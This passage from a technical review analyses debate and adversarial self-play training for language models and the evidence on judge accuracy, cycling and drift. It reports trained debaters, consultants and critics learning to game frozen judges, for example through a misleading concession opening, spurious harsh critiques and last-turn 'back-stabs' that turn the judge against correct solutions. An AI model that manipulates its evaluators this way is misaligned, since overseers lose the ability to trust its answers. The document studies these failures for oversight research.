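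If the critic misses a valid error, the generator receives +1 and the critic −1. If the critic catches it, the rewards are reversed. The generator also receives −1 for an error that fails the test. Before a round of training, 21.5% of the generator's altered steps were valid. Afterward, the share was 25.4% with this penalty, but 12.1% when Chen and colleagues left errors that failed the test out of the generator's training data.

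The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of reasoning steps that people have marked as right or wrong, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after the first round of self-play. For the second round, Chen and colleagues first trained on games between the two newest players, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. It also fell, from 75.0% to 71.6%, in a version with a simpler way of choosing training examples, so the drop is less likely to be an accident of one run.

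They attribute the fall to an unbalanced game. The round 1 generator fooled the round 1 critic with only 13.2% of its valid errors, so the critic may have had little to learn from the games and overfitted. They therefore played the round 1 generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They added these games to the round 1 data and retrained both players from their original weights. The resulting critic reached 77.7%.

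This fixed the accuracy problem, but the generator never trained against the improved critic in round 2, so the run can no longer show how the players respond to each other's latest strategies. The evidence for the explanation is also incomplete, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether the critic that fell to 72.0% had also been retrained from the original weights. If it had continued from round 1, the restart could account for some of the difference.

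They ran a small amount of cross-play. The table gives the share of each generator's altered steps that were valid errors, and the share of those valid errors that each critic missed.

| Generator | Valid errors | Missed by original critic | Missed by round 1 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Round 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

The round 1 critic missed fewer errors than the original critic against every generator, although it had trained only against the original generator. This is evidence of real improvement, and nothing in the table looks like a cycle. The original critic missed a slightly smaller share of the round 2 generator's errors than of the round 1 generator's, but the round 2 generator produced more valid errors. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, which rose from 4.4%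 to 8.3% and then 10.2% against the original critic, and from 2.6% to 3.4% and then 5.0% against the round 1 critic.

The table has no column for the round 2 critic, so it cannot show whether the final generator could still fool the final critic more often than earlier generators could, or whether the critic had regained its lead.

The critic's balance between accepting and rejecting also shifted more than its average accuracy suggests. On PRM800K, a dataset of human-labelled steps that had also supplied its initial training examples, the critic rejected more of both the correct and the wrong steps after round 1. Its recall on correct steps went from 67.8% to 59.4% and then 74.8%, while its recall on wrong steps went from 74.2% to 86.1% and then 76.9%. On DeltaBench, which contains much longer solutions, it accepted more of both in the same round. Recall on correct steps rose from 45.9% to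 68.4%, and recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 49.3%. Hammond and Adam-Day, by contrast, saw a uniform drift towards rejection. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether this critic's balance was settling or would have kept shifting back and forth.

Chen and colleagues did not train new attackers against the saved critics, and they do not report repeating the training with different seeds. They repeated some of the tests in which the critic guided another model's problem solving, but this measures noise in the evaluation, not in the training.

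### An optimiser meant to prevent cycling

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a similar contest between a generator that corrupts correct steps and a reward model that classifies steps as right or wrong. Both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for one that it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the reward model's training data is correct steps and half is errors from current and past generators, to prevent forgetting.

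What sets this run apart is its choice of optimiser. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent uses the previous gradient to anticipate where the game is heading. If $z_t$ holds both players' parameters and $F(z_t)$ the gradients of their losses, the update with step size $\eta$ is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

In the game $xy$, 100 ordinary simultaneous steps move the players outwards from a distance of 1 to about 1.64, while 100 optimistic steps of the same size move them inwards from 1 to about 0.61.

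Juneja and colleagues also add terms that reward randomness and penalise moving far from the initial model. They argue that these terms make each player's objective strongly concave (curved like a dome) in its own strategy, so the optimiser converges quickly to a unique equilibrium. But strong concavity in each player's own strategy does not guarantee convergence. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $-x^2/2 + 2xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise $-y^2/2 + 2xy$. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number, but from $x=y=1$ both players gain by increasing their numbers, so they move away from the equilibrium at zero without limit. The interaction terms would cancel in a zero-sum game, but the training game is not zero-sum, so the added terms would have to be strong enough to outweigh them. Neural network parameters complicate the argument further, and Juneja and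 colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim to have found the equilibrium.

The experiments show that the optimiser helped, but not that it prevented cycling. Juneja and colleagues used the trained reward model to guide a separate solver, whose accuracy across three benchmarks averaged 85.2% with the full method, 79.2% without optimistic updates, 80.9% without the reward for randomness and 78.4% without either. A reward model could be worse for many reasons, and these scores come from the end of training. To connect the gain to cycling, the experiments would need to show that old errors fool the reward model again when optimistic updates are removed. They do not include that test, cross-play, fresh attackers or repeated seeds.

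The only evidence from during training is a set of three sample solutions to one problem, about a die whose numbers change after the first roll. At step 500, the generator miscounts the odd faces. At step 1,000, it misreads the rule for changing the numbers. At step 3,000, it takes a plain average of two probabilities that should have had different weights. The errors become harder to spot, as hoped, but three samples from one problem do not show whether the reward model had learned to catch the earlier kinds of error or would have been fooled by them again later.

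## Debate training on reading comprehension, 2023 and 2024

The first published attempts to train language models for this kind of debate used reading comprehension. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about texts several thousand words long. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the text, so the debaters knew more than the judge without having to reason better. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both quoted from the text, and a program marked the quotes that appeared there. Researchers could check every verdict against the known answer.

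### Anthropic's 2023 run

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described how the AI company Anthropic used fine-tuned versions of its Claude 2 model as debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough for several rounds.

The work began without any reinforcement learning. Radhakrishnan used best-of-n to pick the speeches that the judge found most convincing, and confirmed that this made a debater win more often. Next came reinforcement learning for the debater alone, against a frozen judge. One model wrote both speeches. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the judge's raw scores for the two answers, the speeches earned

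$$R_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad R_B = \ell_B - \ell_A,$$

so the game was zero-sum. An extra reward for generally well-liked writing proved unnecessary. In the last stage the judge trained in parallel with the debater, learning to predict the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

Later papers describe the outcome in conflicting ways. One says that judges became more accurate, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) says that the run failed to show a significant increase. Each description fits a different comparison in the original update. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.1% at the start, 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. These figures average over debaters of many strengths, so they show the effect of training the judge. For any one version of the judge, Radhakrishnan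 saw no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' skill, so the update gives no good evidence that better debaters made the judge more accurate.

This matters because the judge learned from correct answers, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. The judge still learned something about reading debates. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67% on held-out questions, so the advantage of seeing the debate grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points.

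The debater also learned to exploit the judge while the judge was frozen. When arguing for a wrong answer, it opened by conceding that the other choice might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look supported its own. The judge favored arguments with this opening regardless of the evidence. Radhakrishnan says that training the judge in parallel eliminated the problem, but doesn't explain how. The judge may have learned to weigh the evidence, or only to associate this opening with wrong answers. If it learned only the association, the opening had become a "tell" of the kind that Anil and colleagues described, and a debater that dropped it could fool the judge again.

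Later debater checkpoints generally earned higher ratings in a round-robin tournament, and the final judge handled unequal debaters better than earlier judges did. Both the debater and the judge appeared to be improving, but 50 steps and three versions of the judge are too few to show their long-term direction. Radhakrishnan suggested freezing the trained judge and training a new debater on an unfamiliar task to see whether the judge would stay accurate. This would have been close to a fresh-attacker test, but it remained a proposal.

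### Stronger debaters without training

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the relationship between skill and accuracy that had been missing at Anthropic. They did not train the debaters in their main experiments. Instead, they made 20 debaters of different strengths from four existing models, using best-of-n and a method in which another model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. (In a side experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debates made it somewhat better at debating.)

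The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo and received Elo ratings. Each then debated a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for defending correct answers, $E^C$, and incorrect ones, $E^I$. If the Elo model holds, judge accuracy in a debate between two copies is

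$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

If a debater's rating for defending true answers is 100 points higher than its rating for defending false ones, the expected judge accuracy is 64%. A 200-point difference gives 76%. A trick that adds 50 points to both ratings wins more debates against other models but leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rises only if a debater improves faster at defending true answers than false ones, as Khan and colleagues found for their stronger debaters.

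When the GPT-4-Turbo debater chose the best of 16 speeches, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and answers. But selecting among 16 ordinary speeches is a mild form of optimisation. A model trained for thousands of steps can learn to write speeches it would almost never have produced before, including ones that exploit the judge. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether debate would still improve judges' accuracy after the debaters were trained.

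### How Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters

The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adapted to read whole stories. Arnesen and colleagues first taught it to debate by training it on 97 debates between people and 335 between GPT-4-Turbo debaters from the study by Khan and colleagues. They call the result the SFT model, for "supervised fine-tuning".

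Each debate had two turns. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then each wrote a second speech. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, read all four speeches and gave a probability that each side was correct. It had been trained on human judges' verdicts in 851 debates and 760 consultancies, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. Roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong. The judge never trained on speeches from the Llama models and stayed frozen while they learned. It was a much stronger general-purpose model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story.

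The judge needed this preparation because the standard GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the correct answer only half the time.

Arnesen and colleagues used branching rollouts to find out which speeches helped. They picked one side of a debate as the target and sampled two speeches at each of its two turns, which gave four complete debates. Suppose the target writes openings A and B. The judge gives the target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 at the end of the two debates that follow A, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the end of the two that follow B. Each opening's score is the average for its two debates, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. Each second speech gets the score of its own debate. The four debates yield three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings and the two pairs of second speeches. An opening's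 score is noisy because it depends on only two debates.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs without a separate reinforcement learning loop. Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use the size of the difference. If speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ have scores $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$, the desired strength of preference is

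$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $\gamma=7$ for debate. The preference that the model expresses is

$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to speech $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta=0.5$. The loss is

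$$\mathcal{L} = -P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)\;-\;\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

with $\alpha=0.005$ and $y_w$ the better speech. The last term makes the better speech more likely in absolute terms. The paper prints it as $+\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which would do the opposite when minimised, so that is presumably a slip.

In the example, the two openings differ by 0.1, so the model should prefer A with a strength of 67%. The second speeches differ by 0.2, which gives 80%. Ordinary DPO would aim for 100% in both cases. Leaving aside the small last term, the loss is lowest when

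$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\gamma r(y)/\beta}.$$

If one speech scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's should therefore rise to about 16 times its starting value. This ratio is a definite target, and moving the model beyond it does not improve the training objective.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debater in two iterations. In the first, the SFT model debated itself on 1,252 questions, and they trained a new model on the resulting 7,512 pairs of speeches. In the second, the new model debated itself on the same scale, and they pooled the old and new pairs and trained again from the SFT model. Kirchner and colleagues restarted and pooled in a similar way in their prover-verifier rounds, but Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed.

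For comparison, they trained consultants by the same method. All the published results come from checkpoints of the second iteration, tested on 433 questions.

### What changed during training

The table compares the SFT models with the final ones.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 31% to 67% | 36% to about 50% |
| Judge accuracy | up 4 points | no clear trend |
| Quoted words | up 96% | down 70% |
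| Correlation with an untrained judge's win rates | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The win rate given for a debater is the one expected against an average checkpoint, calculated from Elo ratings, whereas a consultant's win rate is how often the judge believed it.

The 4-point gain is small, but Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million. With 433 questions and one verdict per question from each model, a gain of this size could not give so low a value, so the test presumably pools repeated debates or several checkpoints. The p-value also reflects only the variation within this training run. They do not report repeating the two-turn training with other random seeds, although separately trained one-turn debaters showed the same upward trend.

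Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues had the SFT model choose an answer to each question and called the question hard if the model chose wrongly, which happened about a third of the time.

More quotation is a plausible reason for the improvement. Khan and colleagues found that poor use of evidence by the debater defending the truth contributed to 67% of their human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. In the Anthropic run, by contrast, both the amount of quoted text and the accuracy of a given judge stayed roughly constant. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Anthropic debaters started from a much stronger model and may have quoted well already.

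### Why the consultants persuaded without informing

Let $a$ be the share of consultants that the judge believes when they defend the correct answer, and $b$ the share it believes when they defend the wrong one. Since each happens half the time,

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A consultant can win more by getting the judge to believe more true claims (raising $a$), more false claims (raising $b$), or both. Accuracy improves only if $a$ rises more than $b$. Judge accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% across all checkpoints. If it had stayed at that level while the win rate went from 36% to 50%, $a$ would have risen from 54% to 68% and $b$ from 18% to 32%. This would count as drift, even though accuracy did not fall.

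The consultants' behaviour fits this account. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from the first, a tactic that works equally well for either answer. The fall in the number of quoted words is less certain, since Arnesen and colleagues call it barely significant.

A milder interpretation of the rising win rate is that training may have partly removed the judge's excessive distrust of the Llama consultants. The judge had trained on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and at first it believed the Llama consultants only 36% of the time, when 50% would have been right. But removing this bias did not help the judge tell correct consultants from incorrect ones.

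The formulas also explain why consultancy looked worse in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Julian Michael, a coauthor of the 2024 training paper, points out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that their judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Even if that judge believed every correct consultant, it would also have to believe 80% of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 60%. Once the win rate passes 50%, each further point lowers the highest possible accuracy by a point. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants finished training with a win rate of about 50%, so the flat trend might have turned downwards with more training.

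In debate, a trick that works equally well for both answers brings no advantage when both debaters use it. Arnesen and colleagues also suggest that an opponent makes some tricks less effective in training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one. The results with GPT-4o, an untrained judge, support this. Changes in the debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and under the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This is what one would expect if the consultants had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with.

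Part of the difference between those correlations is statistical, though probably not all of it. The consultants' win rates spanned about 14 points and the debaters' 36, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. All else equal, the narrower range would reduce 0.98 to about 0.88. The debaters' rates are also less noisy because they average over many opponents. Both judges are OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, and a weakness they share would not lower either correlation.

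### Why replies seemed to matter little

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge sees arguments for both answers, sees them side by side, and sees replies. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues also tested the trained consultants in two other setups. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's argument for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both arguments together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

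| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy came from letting the judge hear both sides and compare them directly. Double consultancy, in which neither side replies to the other, came within 2 points of debate's accuracy. Judges were also as accurate with one-turn debaters, who never saw an opponent's speech, as with two-turn debaters.

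Refutation may still be useful despite these results. An 8-billion-parameter model may refute badly, or the judge may not know how to use a good refutation. Debate's lead over double consultancy was 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 points on hard ones, so refutation might help when the evidence is less clear. However, the hard group contains fewer than 150 questions, and the two protocols use differently trained models.

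The one-turn experiment provides the paper's cleanest evidence in favour of debate training, because it separates the effect of training from the effect of replies. With one turn, debate and double consultancy are identical at test time: the judge reads one speech for each side, with no replies. Judge accuracy was the same for both at the start of training. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant in every case except against the final consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore made the speeches more informative even when debaters could not reply to each other.

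In these debates the judge seems to have relied mainly on which side had better quotes, so the result is not evidence for the premise of Irving and colleagues that lies are harder to tell than to refute. Relying on quotes may work well for stories and less well elsewhere. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse when debaters could not use verified quotes, and warned that a debater could then invent a different story in which its answer was right. Michael also notes that Google DeepMind's tests on tasks without a hidden text did not show a benefit from debate.

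### What the tournament reveals about the dynamics

Arnesen and colleagues had every checkpoint debate every other checkpoint, a form of cross-play. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the model with the higher average probability from the judge. This removes the advantage of being assigned the easier answer. In the paper's matrix of head-to-head win rates, the final model beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time.

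That figure agrees with the Elo ratings, so a single ranking describes this pair well. A 31% win rate corresponds to a rating 139 points below the average checkpoint, and a 67% win rate to one 123 points above it. The 262-point difference predicts that the final model will win 82% of the time.

But these two checkpoints are the pair least likely to reveal a cycle, because they differ most in overall skill. Suppose that among three neighbouring checkpoints, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each 55% of the time. All three would have the same Elo rating. The matrix would contain the cycle, but with 433 questions each win rate has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the cycle would be hard to distinguish from chance. One could test for it by comparing every entry in the matrix with its Elo prediction and checking whether the errors form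 loops, but Arnesen and colleagues do not report such a test.

Khan and colleagues provide less evidence on this point. To save computation, they matched each of their 20 debaters with only four of its 19 possible opponents. A loop of three debaters can be detected only if all three pairs have met, so these matches could not have revealed most possible loops.

Ratings also depend on who judges and who takes part. Khan and colleagues imposed word limits because GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to debaters that wrote longer arguments. Changing the judge altered the final order of some debaters. Two debaters rated 79 and −60 by model judges produced very similar results with human judges. In the training run, the final model's 67% win rate was measured against the checkpoints in the tournament. Against only copies of the SFT model, it would have scored 82.5%.

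The training setup left little opportunity for a cycle to appear. The pairs of speeches were fixed before each iteration, so the opponent did not react while the model was learning. The players' behaviour could feed back into training only between iterations, which happened once. The checkpoints in the tournament all lie on one path from the SFT model towards the target set by the pooled data. Successful optimisation should produce steady improvement along such a path whether or not the underlying game has cycles.

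The SFT model, the model from the first iteration and the final model represent the stages of that process. These three could form a cycle only if the SFT model beat the final one, but it lost heavily. A longer cycle would need more iterations. The design also prevents the cycle of forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared, because the researchers assign the answers and one debater always defends a false one.

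Nearly all the opponents came from this single run. The exceptions came from a preliminary comparison, in which Arnesen and colleagues trained several models for one iteration with different reward formulas. The chosen formula, based directly on the judge's probability, beat the two closest alternatives in 58% and 59% of debates. Those two beat the SFT model in 76% and 79% of debates, and a model trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67%. These results are consistent with a single ranking, but all the models shared a starting point, a judge and a style of training. None was trained to beat the final debater, so its exploitability remains unmeasured.

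The run does not appear to have converged either. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that further optimisation would make the judge more accurate, which suggests that the debaters were still changing when training stopped. Within that short period, the debaters got better at both winning and informing the judge.

The run also does not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate. Michael notes this limitation because the aim is to train models that give correct answers themselves, whereas here it was the judge that learned more from the debates. A debater with an assigned side never chooses an answer, so it learns from its reward to argue well for whichever answer it is given.

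## A 2026 debate run in which the critic learned to reject correct answers

In 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained debaters without assigned sides. A proposer solved a mathematics problem, a critic responded to the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct ones.

### The game and its rewards

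Wells and colleagues care mostly about the proposer's first solution, because they expect developers to use the trained model without a debate. The systems they have in mind would do alignment research, such as designing experiments or interpreting results. They used mathematics as a substitute because a grading model could compare the solutions with known answers, and they took the problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

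The run used a single proposal and a critic because debates between two proposals had often been unproductive. Without assigned sides, both debaters tended to give essentially the same solution, then agree or argue about details.

One open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was a frozen model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the original Qwen model in another. In the two-turn game, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. The four-turn game added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final reply by the critic. Each player also reasoned privately before its first turn, and each piece of writing could be at most 768 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

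Two comparison runs had no critic. In one, called consultancy, the proposer's reward came from the judge's verdict on its solution alone, which the researchers expected to set a floor for accuracy. In the other, the reward came from the known answer, which they expected to set a ceiling.

Each training step used 64 problems and eight debates per problem, or 512 debates in all. The rewards were zero-sum. For every problem, the researchers put the eight proposer rewards in one group and the eight critic rewards in another, then subtracted each group's average. If $r_i$ is the proposer's reward in debate $i$, the proposer's and critic's advantages are

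$$A^P_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j, \qquad A^C_i = -A^P_i.$$

The second equation follows from the first because the rewards are zero-sum. Training makes outputs more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Separate groups help when one role wins much more often. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and the critic wins seven of the eight debates. The average over both roles is 0.5, so with a shared group all seven losing proposals would get −0.5 and all seven winning critiques +0.5, mostly because of the role rather than what the model wrote. These offsets would cancel over many debates, but in a small sample they add noise. Separate groups seemed to help in small tests by Wells and colleagues.

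### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy was lowest for consultancy, higher for the two debate games and highest for training on known answers, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, so its verdicts were nearly as good a training signal as the known answers, and a critic could do little to improve them.

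In the four-turn game, judge accuracy fell instead. With the Llama judge, it fell steeply after about the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more of the correct solutions. With the Qwen judge, the same change was slower and less extreme.

A small part of such a fall is arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $a$ the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

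$$\text{judge accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

A judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of $1-p$, so its measured accuracy falls as the proposer improves. As a made-up example, suppose $p$ rises from 80% to 90% while $a$ falls from 90% to 40% and $b$ from 30% to 10%. Judge accuracy drops from 86% to 45%. It would have dropped to 50% even if the proposer had not improved, so most of the drop comes from the judge rejecting more answers. Wells and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by also plotting the rejection rate for correct solutions.

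They read transcripts to find the cause and saw that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, saying it was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. They call this the spurious-critique strategy. Such complaints have little bearing on whether the final answer is right, but the Llama judge seemed unable to discount them.

In the four-turn game, the critic also learned a tactic the paper calls a back-stab. The critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, then declared the solution wrong in its last turn.

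The critic learned these tactics even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth. Before training, Wells and colleagues had also adjusted the prompts until the proposer's reward correlated well with its accuracy. That check applied only to the starting model, and the judge's accuracy collapsed dozens of updates later.

A plausible explanation for the slower onset with the Qwen judge is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a tactic that sometimes works. If a judge recognises nearly every correct solution, attacks on those solutions rarely win at first, so the critic gets few rewards to learn from. If this explanation is right, a stronger judge would delay the problem, but this run does not show that it would prevent it.

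### How a proposer can improve while it mostly loses

The proposer kept learning even though the judge was increasingly wrong about its best work. Wells and colleagues suggest that a proposer that will probably lose still has an incentive to give its best solution. The group averages show how this can work.

The following example is illustrative and does not use data from the run. The proposer writes eight solutions to one problem, four correct and four wrong. A win pays 1 and a loss 0. (The real judge had three possible verdicts, and Wells and colleagues wondered whether defining them differently would reduce the judge hacking.)

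| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Judge accuracy | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Advantage of each accepted solution | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| Advantage of each rejected solution | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Total advantage of the correct solutions | +1.5 | +0.5 |
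| Total advantage of the wrong solutions | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Late in training, the proposer loses seven debates out of eight. Three of the losing solutions are correct and receive a small penalty, but the winning solution is also correct and receives a large bonus. On balance, training still favours correct solutions, though only a third as strongly as before.

In general, when a share $p$ of the group is correct, the expected advantages are

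$$\mathbb{E}[A^P \mid \text{correct}] = (1-p)(a-b), \qquad \mathbb{E}[A^P \mid \text{wrong}] = -p(a-b).$$

The proposer's overall win rate no longer appears in the expression. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still give the proposer a useful training signal if it rejects wrong ones even more often. Plotting $a-b$ during training would test whether this happened.

Some problems also stop providing a training signal. If the judge accepts each correct solution with probability 1/4 and never accepts a wrong one, it rejects all four correct solutions about 32% of the time. Every reward in the group is then the same, so every advantage is zero and neither player learns from that problem. If the critic's attacks worked better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, $a-b$ would become negative and the proposer would learn to give wrong answers.

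The critic's advantages are the same numbers with the signs reversed. In the late column, it gets +0.125 for each successful attack, whether the solution was wrong or right, and −0.875 for the one attack that failed, which was on a correct solution. So the strongest training signal in the group discourages the critique that failed to discredit a correct answer.

The proposer's rise in accuracy may also have come partly from learning to finish its solutions within the 768-token limit. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model had already largely mastered MATH, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues used the limit to weaken it. Even a poor judge can see that a solution breaks off without an answer, so this kind of progress could continue despite a lot of judge hacking, while progress on problems that demand harder reasoning might not.

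### Whether a dishonest critic is a fault in the game

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic wins whenever the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest about a correct one, and it speaks last in both games. Because the same tactics appeared with both judges, Wells and colleagues expect them with other models and tasks if the rules stay the same.

Independent evidence supports the second part of this diagnosis. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* compared debates with simultaneous turns to debates with alternating turns, and found that alternating turns significantly favoured the second debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns for this reason. But the 2026 training run cannot separate the effects of speaking last and of a one-sided reward, because the critic had both advantages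 in every debate. A three-turn game ending with the proposer's rebuttal would help to separate them.

Wells and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. Someone must then decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer has an incentive to call every critique spurious, and the players can mislead the judge on a second question.

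The other repair is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic cannot tailor its statement to the proposer's. This alone would not stop a back-stab, because the proposer still could not answer an objection that first appears in the critic's final statement, and would have to learn to expect one. Barring new objections from the last turn would address the tactic more directly, if the judge could enforce the rule.

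A third option is to let the critic win by agreeing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests debate without training the debaters, the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. A trainer could reward the critic when its position matches the judge's verdict, so that it would get no reward for disputing a solution the judge accepts. This would help if the judge resisted bad arguments, but a critic that could persuade the judge of anything would win whichever position it took, so it would have no more reason to be honest than before. The game would also stop being zero-sum, because both players would be rewarded when the critic endorsed a wrong solution that convinced the judge.

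Wells and colleagues doubt that such patches will necessarily add up to a robust protocol. Each could simply expose a subtler failure.

Kenton and colleagues, who ran the other large debate training experiment of 2026, are less worried about dishonest critics. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case. They argue that the protocol can work correctly even when the critic lies, because only the proposer's first turn has to be correct and aligned. Wells and colleagues acknowledge this argument, and the rise in their own proposer's accuracy gives it some support.

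The argument is weaker when one model plays both roles, because the weights deployed as an honest proposer have also been trained thousands of times to mislead a judge. In OpenAI's prover-verifier run, the helpful prover became less accurate late in each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one. The critic's lies can also harm the proposer through the reward, by shrinking the gap $a-b$ from which it learns. A lying critic is tolerable only while that gap stays open, and a developer cannot measure the gap without known answers.

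### A single seed and about 100 steps

The critic's behaviour is a clear case of drift, but the run was too short to show whether it would have settled or reversed.

If the critic had come to win every debate, all the advantages would have been zero and both players would have stopped learning. The curves would have flattened as they do at an equilibrium, even if a better proposer could have beaten the critic. Alternatively, the proposer might have found a defence, such as using its rebuttal to warn the judge that the critic was about to change its mind. The rejections would then have fallen until the critic found another tactic, which could have been the start of a cycle. The frozen judge could not have adapted in either case. Wells and colleagues did not report matches between checkpoints from different points in training, whereas Kenton and colleagues ran such matches between neighbouring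 checkpoints.

The published curves come from one random seed. The researchers estimate that 100 steps of the four-turn game cost about $250, and that three repeats of four set-ups would have cost about $3,000. They say the results were consistent with their other experiments but that they had not yet done a larger analysis.

The researchers also acknowledge a bias towards debate. They were to some extent aiming for a positive result, worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and spent little effort on improving the Llama judge. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore weak evidence that debate is better. The evidence of judge hacking is more convincing because it went against what they hoped to find and appeared with two different judges, although those runs shared a dataset and a starting model for the players.

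Another missing control is a static critic, which comments on solutions but is never trained. Without it, debate's lead over consultancy could come from having any critique at all, rather than from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a group studying debate as a training method, found no clear benefit from optimising the critic when it simulated training with best-of-n selection.

Wells and colleagues described the project as unfinished. They planned to revise the game's rules and try protocols that compare two proposals. The group does not seem to have published a later paper, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, still cites these early results.

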